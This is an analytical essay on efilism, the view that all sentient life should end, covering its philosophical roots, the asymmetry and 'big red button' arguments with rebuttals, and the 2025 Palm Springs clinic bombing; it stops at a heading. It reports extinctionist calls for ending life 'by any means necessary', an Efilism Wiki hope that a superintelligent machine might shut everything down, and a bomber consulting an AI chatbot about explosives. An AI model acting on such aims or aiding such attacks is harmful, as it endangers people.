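# Efilism: the online philosophy that seeks the end of all sentient life

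## Where efilism came from: pessimism, antinatalism and Inmendham's videos

Efilism is the view that all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel, should end because of the suffering it contains. The name comes from "life" spelled backwards. Gary Mosher, an American who posts videos on YouTube as Inmendham, coined it around 2011. Efilism grew out of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. Most antinatalists hope that people will choose to stop having children. Efilists want animal life to end as well as human life, and many would accept an ending that nobody had chosen.

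Efilism's ideas are much older than its name, but most people who know the name know it because of a bombing. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that a manifesto attributed to him named efilism as the truth he wanted to see win and pointed readers to the videos Mosher makes as Inmendham. Mosher denounced the bombing in a video the next day. The Long Beach Post reported that neither Mosher nor efilism had been well known until then.

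### Forerunners

In a Greek legend that Plutarch preserved, King Midas asks Silenus, the companion of the wine god, what is best for humans. Silenus answers that it is best never to be born, and second best to die as soon as possible. The first half of his answer is antinatalism, and the second is promortalism, the view that it is better for those already alive to die sooner. Writers disagree about how far promortalism goes. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes it as a view that allows or even promotes suicide but opposes harming anyone else. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, writes in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that on one interpretation it could justify murder.

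The eleventh-century Syrian poet al-Ma'arri has a fair claim to be the first thoroughgoing antinatalist. The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick, an efilist and antinatalist podcaster, make this claim in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024) and collect the verses that support it. Al-Ma'arri called procreation a sin, wrote that a people would do better to perish than to multiply, and saw abstaining from procreation as the remedy. Later in life he also gave up animal products because of the needless suffering that people inflict on animals. Some of this was personal, since smallpox had blinded him at the age of four, and the epitaph he chose calls his life his father's crime against him. But he had no reason to expect that his children would go blind too, so Häyry and Sukenick take him to be judging life in general.

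Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, argued in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) that it would not be enough for humanity to die out through chastity, because the world would sooner or later produce something like us again and the misery would restart. He therefore wanted to end life throughout the universe. According to Torres in Truthdig, Hartmann had no idea how anyone would do this but expected that a means would one day become apparent. Marie Huot, a French campaigner for animals and for birth control, had the same wish without the metaphysics. She told an interviewer in 1892 that she was not a bad person, but that she would become a criminal the day she had the means to blow up the universe, herself included.

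Later writers noticed how much these figures resemble efilists. The resemblance shows that the conclusion is old, but it is not evidence that Mosher took it from any of them.

### Negative utilitarianism

Moral philosophers reached the same conclusion by a different argument, and most of them wanted to avoid it. Utilitarianism judges actions by how much they add to or subtract from wellbeing. Negative utilitarianism counts only the reduction of suffering, or puts it first. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this has an awkward consequence, because the surest way to end all suffering is to get rid of everyone who can suffer. J. J. C. Smart later repeated the point, and Häyry and Sukenick give it as the reason the theory stayed unpopular.

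The bioethics article *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* calls antinatalism and extinctionism "logical conclusions" of negative utilitarianism. It notes that critics have used this outcome as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to something absurd. The argument doesn't work against efilists because they accept the outcome.

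### Benatar's asymmetry

Present-day antinatalism owes most to the South African philosopher David Benatar, who published his central argument in a 1997 article and expanded it in the book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He compares two cases, one in which a possible person comes to exist and one in which that person never does.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
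| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys that good |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

On the pain row, never existing is plainly better. On the pleasure row, Benatar argues that never existing is no worse, because pleasure is good for the person who has it but its absence deprives nobody. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. It follows that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose life is delightful apart from one pinprick. Benatar also argues that most lives are quite bad and that well-known psychological biases lead people to overrate them, but the table does not depend on this second argument.

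Everything hangs on the right-hand column, where absent pain and absent pleasure get different treatment. Benatar defends this, as *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* sets out, by claiming that it best explains four other judgements that most people already make:

1. We have a strong duty not to create someone who will suffer, and no matching duty to create someone who will be happy.
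2. It makes sense to avoid having a child for that child's sake. It is odd to have one for that child's sake.
3. We can regret, on behalf of a miserable person, that we brought them into the world. We do not regret, on behalf of a happy person who never existed, that we failed to.
4. We are sad to hear of suffering people in a distant country, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

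The main objection is that the argument treats absent pleasure and absent pain inconsistently. It counts absent pleasure as "not bad" because nobody exists to miss it, yet counts absent pain as good even though nobody exists to be glad of it. If the two are treated alike, either absent pain is merely "not bad" or absent pleasure is bad. In either case, whether a life is worth starting depends on how much pain and pleasure it would hold, and a happy enough life can be worth starting.

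Benatar replies that absent pain is good judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed, not good for a non-person. He also thinks both repairs give the wrong verdicts. Calling the avoidance of a wretched life "not bad" is too weak, since we think it positively good. And if absent pleasure were bad, we would have to regret every happy person who was never conceived, which he finds too strong.

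The second half of that reply seems stronger than the first. If we can judge pain by the interests of someone who might have existed, it seems we should be able to judge pleasure that way too, and Benatar needs the four judgements to explain why we can't. But those judgements have other possible explanations. The first might reflect the common belief that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to benefit. Many antinatalists don't rely on the asymmetry at all. Häyry and Sukenick, who both want human reproduction to stop, dismiss it as "incomprehensible".

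The table applies to any being that can feel pain, but antinatalists differ on whether to include animals. Anthropocentric antinatalism concerns only human births. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, is a clear example, since its founder hopes that other species will thrive once people have gone. Sentiocentric antinatalism concerns the births of all beings that can feel, and Benatar's argument has that scope. He has since qualified it by saying that wild animals do no wrong by breeding, because they are not moral agents. He allows that it would still be better if they didn't breed, and that we might even call their breeding "pro tanto preventworthy", meaning that there is some reason to prevent it, though stronger reasons against interfering could outweigh that reason.

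Antinatalists can try to persuade people to stop having children, but they can't persuade wild animals, so anyone who wants those animals to stop existing has to bring it about without their agreement. Benatar calls the idea that humans should do this "hubris", given our record, but efilists think that leaving the animals to suffer is worse.

### Starting a life and ending one

Accepting the whole of Benatar's table does not by itself give anyone an argument for ending a life. Absent pleasure is "not bad" in the fourth cell only because nobody exists to be deprived of it. Death, however, takes future goods away from an existing person who has an interest in carrying on. A life can therefore be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Benatar compares this to a play that may not be bad enough to walk out of, though you would have stayed at home had you known what it was like. A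 person who already exists can also have a right not to be killed, whatever one thinks about births.

The promortalist writer Jiwoon Hwang tried to close this gap. *Efilism*, an unfinished draft by the Wikipedia user Zero Contradictions, summarises his argument that if absent pleasure is not bad for those who never exist, it is not bad for those who have ceased to exist either, because they too are not there to miss it. But death deprives someone who was alive, with attachments and things left to do, whereas Benatar's claim about absent pleasure concerns cases where no such person ever existed. Benatar also holds that annihilation is bad in itself, in addition to the loss of pleasures. Hwang denied that his view made it permissible to kill people without their consent, and gave autonomy and the right to life as possible reasons.

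So getting from "better never to have been" to "better to end it all" requires at least two more premises. One is that death does no serious harm to the one who dies, or none that could outweigh the suffering it prevents. The other is that preventing suffering may justify ending a life even when its owner refuses. Strict negative utilitarianism supplies both, because it gives no weight to lost happiness and holds that consent matters only when ignoring it causes suffering. In Truthdig, Torres describes efilism as antinatalism combined with promortalism and based on negative utilitarianism. Benatar accepts neither of these additions to antinatalism.

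### Mosher names it

Mosher was making videos well before he had a word for his position. According to Zero Contradictions, he started in 2007 and has made an estimated 15,000 videos and monologues. The Long Beach Post reported hundreds of videos, some with thousands of views. Mosher reduces life to four linked forces: consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction. He considers addiction the most important because it ties creatures to wants that work against them.

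The name reverses "life", and Mosher has said that he also liked it because it sounds a little like "evil", which, Torres explains, is how he regards people who favour existence. Taken literally, the word means opposition to all life, including bacteria, and Häyry and Sukenick classify efilism as the belief that all life has negative value. They add that efilists mostly talk about suffering. Opposing all life is consistent with that focus if one shares Hartmann's worry that plants and microbes left behind could eventually evolve into something that feels. The efilist forum on Reddit opposed both life and suffering, describing DNA and the suffering of sentient consciousness as "the greatest problem in the universe".

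The exact date when the word "efilism" was coined is uncertain. Zero Contradictions gives 2 September 2011 and cites Häyry and Sukenick, but their account of efilism's rise gives only the year. Their references include a video called "Efilist 1", which an account named "efilist" uploaded on 3 September 2011, and this is consistent with the word being coined around that week. Pozzoli dates efilism to the late 2000s, which could still be right if he means the ideas in Mosher's first videos and not the word.

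From there it spread mainly through video debates. In a 2012 video, Mosher debated Corey Anton, a professor and keen defender of having children, and other users posted replies, which drew further replies. Sukenick released the film *The EFIList* in 2016 and later took part in the podcast *Exploring Antinatalism*. Cambridge University Press published her 2024 book with Häyry, though its main argument is for voluntary antinatalism, and she and Häyry disagree in print about wild animals. By then efilism had entered academic debate, but its following was still online, and Pozzoli describes most adherents as clustered around a few influencers.

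### How many efilists there are

Nobody has a good figure for the number of efilists. Torres guesses "perhaps a few hundred adherents in total" but gives no basis for it. The forum r/efilism, which Reddit shut down after the Palm Springs bombing, had over 10,000 members according to Zero Contradictions and over 12,000 according to Baxter (2025), in *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?*. Baxter also reports 14,400 YouTube followers for Inmendham and more than 230,000 members for Reddit's general antinatalist forum.

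The estimates differ because Torres was guessing at the number of convinced efilists, while Baxter was counting members of a Reddit forum. Joining the forum takes one click and requires no commitment. People join to argue, out of curiosity, or because they are miserable and the title caught their eye, and many never return but remain members. The count also misses anyone who read the forum or watched Mosher without joining. If 300 of the 12,000 members, or one in forty, were convinced efilists, Torres's guess and Baxter's count would both be right.

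The number of convinced efilists also depends on what counts as being convinced. Mosher counts people who understand the principle, and has said that he has no problem with an antinatalist who has a child tomorrow. Someone else might count only people who would press the "big red button", an imaginary device that ends all sentient life at once. A survey could ask people about this, but neither estimate is based on one. The membership figure is better evidence of how many people had come across efilism and were curious enough to click.

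## What efilists argue, and how their critics answer

Nobody has written an official statement of efilism. Mosher has made his case across thousands of videos, and supporters have added to it on wikis, podcasts and forums. Most of what they say fits into an argument with four steps:

1. Living things run on need, and pleasure is only the relief of a need.
2. No amount of pleasure makes up for suffering that someone did not choose.
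3. Anyone who could end all sentient life at once should therefore do it.
4. Only humans could do it, so they must end animal life before they die out themselves.

The first two steps are claims about what is good and bad, and many antinatalists accept something like them. Most antinatalists disagree with efilists about the third step, which introduces killing.

### Pleasure and need

Mosher's four forces (consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction) amount to a view of animals as driven by their wants. An animal has to eat, so it eats other living things, and then it breeds more animals that have to eat. Addiction keeps this going because going without hurts. On this view, a meal only removes a hunger that would never have existed without the animal, so it adds nothing good to the world. The Efilism Wiki, a site that sets out the doctrine for supporters, describes even the need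 for pleasure as "a problem, not a benefit or solution", and concludes that a machine producing nothing but ecstasy would be pointless too.

But many pleasures don't satisfy a felt need. Someone who hears a good tune through an open window wasn't suffering from the lack of it a minute earlier. Even when there was a need, the pleasure can go well beyond relief. Plain rice ends hunger as completely as a superb dinner does, but people still have a reason to prefer the dinner. Wanting isn't always unpleasant either, since a good appetite is part of enjoying a meal.

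An efilist can reply that the person at the window did need stimulation and hadn't noticed. But a need that nobody feels isn't suffering, so satisfying it doesn't relieve any suffering, and it is no longer clear why having the need was bad. Efilists would have a stronger argument if they granted that some pleasures are real goods and argued that too much suffering comes with them.

### Weighing happiness against suffering

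Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. In *The Philosophy To End All Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Häyry and Sukenick compare human reproduction to that city. They argue that if a family line goes on long enough, someone in it will have a truly miserable life, and that everyone who kept the line going shares the blame.

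An activist for the Pro-Extinction Movement, a group that began in 2024 and wants as much life as possible to end, makes the same point in the tract *Extinctionism*. The activist, who credits ChatGPT with the argument, asks how many people may suffer terribly so that others can enjoy themselves, and thinks there is no answer because pleasure and suffering can't be measured on a common scale. That may be true, but the lack of an agreed way to compare them doesn't show that pleasure counts for little or nothing against suffering, as efilism requires.

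Suppose a world contains 1,000 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness and gets 990, while a strict negative utilitarian counts only the 10 units of suffering.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Strict negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inhabited world** | 1,000 | 10 | +990 | −10 |
| **Empty world** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

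The classical utilitarian prefers the inhabited world by 990 units, and the strict negative utilitarian prefers the empty one by 10. The negative utilitarian's score stays the same even if the happiness rises to a million units, or if the suffering is spread so thinly that nobody has anything worse than a headache.

Other positions fall in between. If one unit of suffering counts as much as *w* units of happiness, the inhabited world scores 1,000 − 10*w*, which is above zero whenever *w* is less than 100. So someone could think suffering matters fifty times as much as happiness and still want to keep this world.

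The headaches are a serious problem for the strict view because very few people would end a world of happy lives to spare its inhabitants some headaches. Efilists usually respond that the real world is nothing like that. The tract says that more than 99.9% of animals die before adulthood, and the Efilism Wiki compares 540 million years of animal suffering with less than 100,000 years of human wrongdoing. T. K. Van Allen, a Canadian philosopher and biologist whose analysis Zero Contradictions summarises, names altruism, a negative form of hedonism and an excess of pain over pleasure as the three premises of efilism. Van Allen rejects all three and thinks that pain and pleasure balance out in the long run.

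Appealing to the amount of pain changes the argument, though, from the claim that no happiness could ever be enough to the claim that there isn't enough happiness. The second claim could stop being true. The philosopher David Pearce hopes that genetic engineering will make it false, and considers this more achievable than persuading humanity to end itself. Häyry and Sukenick answer that such plans are completely unrealistic.

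Efilists also answer that no blissful world could be guaranteed to stay blissful. *Extinctionism* extends this argument, preferring extinction even to a world without suffering if any risk of suffering remained. But an empty planet carries a risk too, because sentient life could evolve again. Some efilists want plants and microbes gone for this reason, but that would address the risk on only one planet, and anyone who won't tolerate the smallest risk of future suffering has to worry about all the others.

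### The big red button

In 1958, R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Under that theory, this "benevolent world-exploder" would have a duty to do so.

Efilists turned much the same thought experiment into a test of commitment, the big red button. Zero Contradictions points out two changes. Smart's ruler kills only humans, while the button ends all life. Smart also stipulated that nobody would feel anything, whereas many efilists would press the button even if it caused enormous pain, as long as it prevented more.

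In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson argued that other forms of consequentialism face a similar problem, so Smart's objection is no reason to prefer them. Take classical utilitarianism and the inhabited world above, which scores 990. If someone could painlessly kill everyone in it and replace them with a new population with 2,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the new world would score 1,990, so a classical utilitarian would have to approve of the killing.

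Knutsson's reply works against a classical utilitarian who uses Smart's case to claim the better theory, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks both killings are wrong. That person can conclude that any theory that compares only the totals before and after a killing is missing something, most obviously that people have a claim not to be killed.

Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism. It accepts that the traditional version requires the end of all sentient life, and it replaces the focus on suffering with one on frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy. Ending all sentient life would frustrate that need in everyone who wanted to go on living, so the calculation includes the harm of overriding them.

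*Extinctionism* replies to the objection that pressing the button would violate people's consent. It argues that nobody consents to being born and that life is full of further violations of consent, so anyone who cares about consent should want to end them all. This treats violations of consent as something to minimize, so that one huge violation now is justified if it prevents more later. Most people who object to the button on grounds of consent think instead that each person has a right to refuse, and that a stranger can't cancel that right by pointing to how many refusals other people will ignore in future.

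Benatar would not press the button, according to Zero Contradictions. In a 2017 debate with Sam Harris, he also opposed a painless version, because people who already exist have an interest in continuing to exist. Häyry examines this position in *Introducing bipolar pessimism* (2026). Most pessimists, including Schopenhauer, saw death as a release from a bad life. Benatar thinks that life is bad and that death is usually bad too, a combination Häyry calls "bipolar pessimism".

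Häyry sorts views by whether they hold that all lives are bad and whether they hold that being dead can be bad. Benatar and the efilists agree that all lives are bad. Benatar also thinks being dead can be bad, but efilists disagree because the dead feel nothing. Much of the dispute about the button is therefore about whether death can harm someone who doesn't experience it.

Häyry thinks Benatar's answer is consistent but not fully supported. Benatar says that existing beings usually have an interest in continuing to live, but also that "even the best lives are very bad". If the second claim is right, one can fairly ask why that interest would be so common or so weighty. Benatar's best answer is probably that people have plans and attachments, however an outsider judges their quality of life. An efilist might reply that the dead cannot miss their plans and attachments, but this implies that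 a painless murder does not harm its victim, which is hard to believe.

No such button exists, but the Efilism Wiki suggests that a superintelligent machine might one day serve the same purpose. It would either find a permanent safeguard against suffering or shut down everything, including itself.

### Wild animals and the charge of hubris

Zero Contradictions quotes an interview in which Mosher hoped for "a graceful decline in human population", after which the last generation would "gracefully disinfect the planet". If people died out before doing this, wild animals would go on eating each other for as long as the planet could support them, and no other species could stop it.

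This gives efilists a reason to keep humanity going for now. *Extinctionism* calls for "a strong and healthy Humanity" to end suffering first for animals, then for any life elsewhere in the universe, and finally for humans. A reader who commented on Häyry and Sukenick's article argued that efilists can't be antinatalists, since "by any means necessary" could include having more children. That seems right about the strict version of efilism. If ending all suffering required another five generations of people, a consistent efilist would have to want those generations to be born.

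Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher who wants humans to die out so that other animals can flourish, credits efilists with promoting antinatalism and often veganism. But in *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) she calls the plan to end nonhuman life "a hubris I am not convinced humans have the right to exert". She notes that people already cull wild animals, usually to correct an imbalance that people caused. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, dismisses efilism as "more human hubris, thinking we know what's best for the natural world". Benatar bases his own charge of hubris on humanity's poor record of reducing suffering.

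Efilists answer that leaving wild animals alone means abandoning them. They can cite Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering who is not an antinatalist. In a short 2017 book, he argued that wild animals make up more than 99% of sentient beings, and that the case against new births is much stronger for them than for humans. The critics would intervene with some animals too. MacCormack would sterilise every animal now kept for meat or milk, and Knight would phase out domesticated animals, including pets.

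MacCormack and Knight can say that people created farm animals and are responsible for them, which is not true of wild animals. That distinction is fair, but it shows only that people owe farm animals more, not that they owe wild animals nothing. The efilist answer also proves less than efilists want. If it is wrong to abandon a suffering animal, the natural conclusion is that someone should help it, for instance by treating a disease. To conclude that someone should kill it, along with every animal that is doing well, efilists need the earlier claim that happiness carries no weight.

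Benatar's objection about humanity's record is convincing only as long as nobody knows how to intervene without making things worse. If someone found a safe and painless method, he would have to rely on another of his objections, that existing animals have an interest in staying alive.

Häyry takes a more cautious position, which he named Vexan in a 2024 video essay, short for "Voluntarily Extinctionist Antinatalism". He wants everyone to stop having children, but only through a free and informed choice, so he accepts persuasion but not coercion or manipulation. He would also stop the breeding of farm animals even though they can't agree to it, since they can't agree to being bred either.

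He doesn't extend this argument to wild animals. He says a utilitarian shouldn't do something that can't be expected to bring a benefit, and that too little is known about how to reduce wild births or what would follow. He also suspects that people would intervene partly to ease their own minds. Unlike MacCormack, he allows that better knowledge might change the answer.

### Marzipan

Häyry devised a thought experiment that removes most of these complications. You are the last human alive, and you are dying. Your companion Marzipan, the last guinea pig, is healthy and could live for some time, but as far as you know, her life would be quite miserable without your care. Should you end her life painlessly before you die?

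Marzipan's death would upset no ecosystem, cause no grief, and affect no future guinea pigs. Häyry expected Benatar to agree that Marzipan should die, because Benatar holds that a pregnant woman is morally required to have an abortion before the fetus becomes sentient, which he puts at around 28 to 30 weeks.

They discussed the case on Sukenick's podcast, in the episode *We have to talk about marzipAN*, and Benatar did not agree. He said it would be right to euthanise Marzipan if she were suffering unspeakably now, but she would live normally for a significant period before the suffering starts, which makes the case harder. Marzipan already has an interest in continuing to live, whereas on his view an early fetus does not, so the two positions are consistent.

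Part of the disagreement is about the facts. Häyry describes Marzipan's life as turning miserable without her companion, while Benatar describes her as living normally for a good while first. Someone who accepts Benatar's principle could still decide to end her life if the misery would come soon enough and be bad enough, but Benatar rejects the idea that her remaining good days count for nothing. A strict negative utilitarian would not need to consider how soon or how severe the misery would be, because a single bad day ahead would be enough to justify ending her life.

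Benatar added that the dilemma isn't really about antinatalism, since Marzipan already exists. Even someone who would end Marzipan's life, given her poor prospects, isn't committed to pressing the big red button, because it would also kill billions of creatures whose prospects are good.

### Violence

In Truthdig, Torres quotes someone described only as "one leading advocate" of efilism. This person says that if you could end suffering tomorrow, probably anything would be justifiable, "by any means necessary". The advocate would hate to see every living thing die slowly and in agony, but would accept it if it were the only way to bring about sentient extinction.

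The Pro-Extinction Movement's position is less different than it sounds. *Extinctionism* describes the movement as lawful and opposed to self-harm and violence. But the same tract accepts suffering needed to end a larger amount of suffering, and expresses hope, though no promise, that the final extinction will be quick and painless. It also dismisses the objection from consent as a defence mechanism. The movement's position seems to be that violence is wrong now but that overriding everyone's wishes would be right at the end.

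Mosher's remarks after the Palm Springs bombing follow a similar pattern. Zero Contradictions, drawing on the Long Beach Post, quotes him as writing that he does not "encourage or incite any social violence" and as saying in a video that "the end game will require some unpleasant activity".

A strict negative count, which considers only suffering, can favour pressing the button and still oppose a harmful act that leaves life going. Suppose the future holds a million units of suffering. A button that caused 1,000 units and prevented all the rest would leave the world 999,000 units better off. An attack that also caused 1,000 units, in injuries, fear and grief, but let life continue would prevent at most what its victims would have suffered later. If that were 50 units, the attack would leave the world 950 units worse off. Häyry argues more generally in *Introducing bipolar pessimism* that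 killing all living beings is not a realistic option, so an attempt would lead to some other outcome, probably one with more suffering.

An efilist might answer that the attack could bring extinction closer. With these figures, it would have to raise the chance of ending all life by about one in a thousand to break even, and a much smaller increase would be enough for anyone who thinks the future holds vastly more suffering. But there would have to be some evidence that violence raises the chance at all, and the efilists' own reasoning suggests that it lowers it. They think that only humans can end animal suffering, so they need people who are capable of doing so and willing to listen to them. Violence kills some of those people and repels others. Mosher himself complained that the bombing could damage the movement. A calculation that includes tiny chances of success must also include the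 chances of setting the cause back, which look considerably larger.

The button argument does not justify violence in the world as it is, but this conclusion depends entirely on the prediction that violence won't work. Someone who accepts "by any means necessary" has no other objection to an atrocity, and a person who is angry or desperate enough may persuade himself that it will work. Benatar's objection doesn't depend on that prediction, because if existing beings have an interest in living on, killing them wrongs them whether or not the plan succeeds.

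Sukenick has called for "real separation" between "horrific philosophical conclusions" and what people should do. According to Zero Contradictions, she has also said that she has had to "talk people down" from killing at random.

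## The Palm Springs bombing of May 2025 and the evidence of its motive

Before May 2025, according to Pozzoli, nobody had linked efilism to an act of ideological violence. On the morning of Saturday 17 May, Guy Edward Bartkus, from Twentynine Palms in the California desert, detonated a car bomb outside a Palm Springs clinic run by American Reproductive Centers. Bartkus was the only person who died, and the four injured bystanders went to hospital and later went home, the journalist Doug Kari reported.

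The blast gutted the building, but the clinic told reporters that its staff, eggs and embryos were unharmed, according to Good Morning America (2025). Reports differ on how the embryos survived. The Intercept, citing the clinic's director, reported that the clinic kept them at another site. NBC Palm Springs' *A Community Shaken* (2026) reports that an FBI agent and a deputy fire chief ran into the wrecked building and restored power, saving hundreds of embryos in the storage tanks. The second account is probably correct because it names both men and fits the clinic's statement that its laboratory was undamaged.

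### The case against Daniel Park

Two days after the attack, Akil Davis, who ran the FBI's Los Angeles office, said that Bartkus had acted alone (NBC Palm Springs, *FBI Confirms Bombing Suspect's Manifesto, Military-Grade Device in Palm Springs Terror Attack*, 2025). On 3 June, however, agents arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, when he landed in New York after Poland deported him.

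The Justice Department made the allegations in a press release the next day, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors said Park had supplied Bartkus with chemicals that can be used in explosives, some of them only days before the attack. He had also stayed at Bartkus's home from 25 January to 8 February 2025, and the two had run experiments in the garage. Investigators found that Bartkus had consulted an AI chatbot about explosives. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing.

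Prosecutors charged Park with providing material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* mentions a later indictment for malicious destruction of property. Park died in federal custody in Los Angeles on 24 June, and the county medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His death ended the prosecution before trial, so the allegations against him remain unproven.

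No fuller official account of the attack appears to have come out since. On the first anniversary, Rosen (2026) reported in *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* that the clinic was a few months from moving back into its rebuilt premises. Its owner, Maher Abdallah, had paid for Bartkus's funeral and believed Bartkus was a troubled young man misled by unusual ideologies online.

### What officials said about the motive

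Davis first spoke of "nihilistic ideations", and an FBI spokesperson mentioned evidence of "antinatalist views", according to Michigan Public (2025). On 19 May Davis told NBC Palm Springs that investigators were still piecing together how the ideology had turned into terrorism. By June the Justice Department, citing an FBI affidavit, had attributed the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". It summarized these as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist.

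The word "efilism" does not appear in the press release, and reporters who covered the complaint don't attribute it to the affidavit. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, mention only antinatalism and "pro-mortalist" statements. Kari mentions efilism, but his source for the link is online posts that his own newspaper had reviewed.

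Prosecutors probably took the term "pro-mortalism" from Bartkus, who applied it to himself, so their use of it doesn't mean that they considered efilism and ruled it out. Some of what they cited against Park also closely resembles efilism. According to The Blaze's *FBI arrests alleged accomplice in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, the complaint quotes an online question from April 2025 about a button that would wipe out an isolated tribe, ending its suffering and speeding up the extinction of life on Earth. Park allegedly answered "yes". Unlike the big red button, this one would leave everyone else alive.

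"Anti-pro-life" is a confusing phrase, because in the United States "pro-life" normally means opposed to abortion. Pozzoli reports that Bartkus used "pro-lifers" to mean efilism's opponents in general. Baxter read his call for a "war against pro-lifers" differently, as an apparent reference to past bombings of clinics by opponents of abortion. Pozzoli's reading fits the target better. The Intercept pointed out that the clinic didn't offer abortions, and someone angry about abortion bans would have had little reason to attack a place that helps people have children.

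### What Bartkus said

Most of the evidence about Bartkus's reasons comes from his website and a 30-minute recording on it. His father told the Long Beach Post that the voice sounded like his son's, and investigators quoted the recording in the complaint against Park.

Bartkus was familiar with efilism. In the recording he quoted Mosher's saying that life has "no carrot, only the whip", and referred to Mosher by both his first name and his screen name. Pozzoli describes a website with a map of the ideologies close to efilism, a reading list and answers to objections. Bartkus said he had chosen a fertility clinic because it stood for having children.

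He also wanted publicity. He said the attack was meant "to get people's attention", complained that social media companies were censoring efilist content, and tried to livestream the bombing. This helps to explain how an efilist could justify to himself an attack that would leave almost all suffering in place. If he believed the publicity would win converts, he could count them as part of what the bombing would achieve.

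But Bartkus gave personal reasons too. He said it came down to being "angry that I exist". On his website he wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable relationships and impulsive behaviour. He had long had suicidal thoughts and hadn't expected to live past his twenties, according to The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing*. In early June, Ding and colleagues wrote that investigators had not said whether he meant to die in the attack. He almost certainly did, since his website's banner promised visitors a recording of his suicide.

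Bartkus wrote that the death of his best friend, Sophie Tinney, had pushed him "over the edge". Tinney had died the month before the bombing. Prosecutors charged her boyfriend with murder, though a prosecutor told the court that she might have persuaded him to kill her. Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic* quotes Bartkus on how hard it was to lose her when there was "nobody else you really relate to".

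Grief over Tinney's death can't explain why the two men were experimenting in the garage, because Park's two-week visit ended on 8 February and she died in April. It could still explain why Bartkus attacked, or why he attacked when he did. No public evidence shows that he and Park had a target in mind in February, and a YouTube account associated with Bartkus reportedly showed test explosions, so he may have been interested in explosives for their own sake.

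Bartkus's grief is also hard to separate from his beliefs, because Tinney, the close friend he had lost, seems to have shared his view of life. The Long Beach Post found a Tumblr account linked to Tinney whose owner identified as an efilist, and a video in which a woman who appears to be Tinney praises Mosher.

One reason for caution about Bartkus's philosophical explanation is that a man who wants his death to count for something has a motive to present it as a matter of principle. But he didn't hide his anger, his diagnosis or his grief, all of which made the attack look less principled. His account is probably sincere, but he may not have known which of his reasons mattered most.

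### Efilist, promortalist or nihilist

Bartkus called himself a promortalist, but Torres calls him an efilist. Pozzoli agrees with Torres and says Bartkus used the two words interchangeably. In *Killing for Nothing*, an analysis for the national security site Lawfare, Baumgartner (2025) puts promortalists "beyond even the efilist realm". He describes them as people who accept what efilists believe and also think that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, with or without their consent.

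Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "promortalist". Pozzoli's definition rules out harming others, so a man who bombs a clinic isn't acting as a promortalist. Under Baumgartner's definition, every promortalist is an efilist. Bartkus seems to have used "promortalism" for his view that death should come sooner, and "efilism" for what he wanted the world to accept as truth. "Efilist" is therefore accurate under either definition, and it is the more informative word because it names his goal. "Antinatalist" is also accurate, but it covers Benatar and many others who oppose violence.

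The word "nihilistic" is harder to defend. A nihilist, in the philosophical sense, thinks that nothing has objective value and that there are no moral duties. But according to Baumgartner, the Canadian extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino points out that efilism claims a moral imperative to destroy sentient life.

Bartkus's reading list included transcripts from a YouTube channel that allegedly belonged to the gunman who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. According to Pozzoli, the speaker says that he differs from the efilists in several ways but supports them because he hates "life and value". That reason differs from the efilists' own, because they can't reject value in general when their whole argument depends on suffering being bad.

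Baumgartner accepts that efilism isn't nihilistic, but he discusses the bombing as part of a trend of "nihilistic violent extremism", US law enforcement's label for violence driven by hatred of humanity or society at large. The Justice Department applies the label to 764, an online network that exploits children. Baumgartner also discusses No Lives Matter, an offshoot of 764 that wants society to collapse. He sees the same contempt for life in Bartkus's writings, but that similarity doesn't show a connection, and he cites no evidence that Bartkus belonged to either group.

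Gizmodo complains that the FBI's definition is loose enough to cover all kinds of ideologies, yet thinks "nihilism" suits a philosophy of destroying humanity "for nebulous ends". Efilism's end is clear, however repugnant the means. The label may be useful to police as a category for attacks on people in general, including attacks by someone with strict moral beliefs, but it is misleading as a description of Bartkus's motive. Someone who believes in a duty to end suffering can at least consider the argument that violence will cause more of it, whereas a nihilist recognises no such duty.

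### How Mosher, antinatalists and Reddit responded

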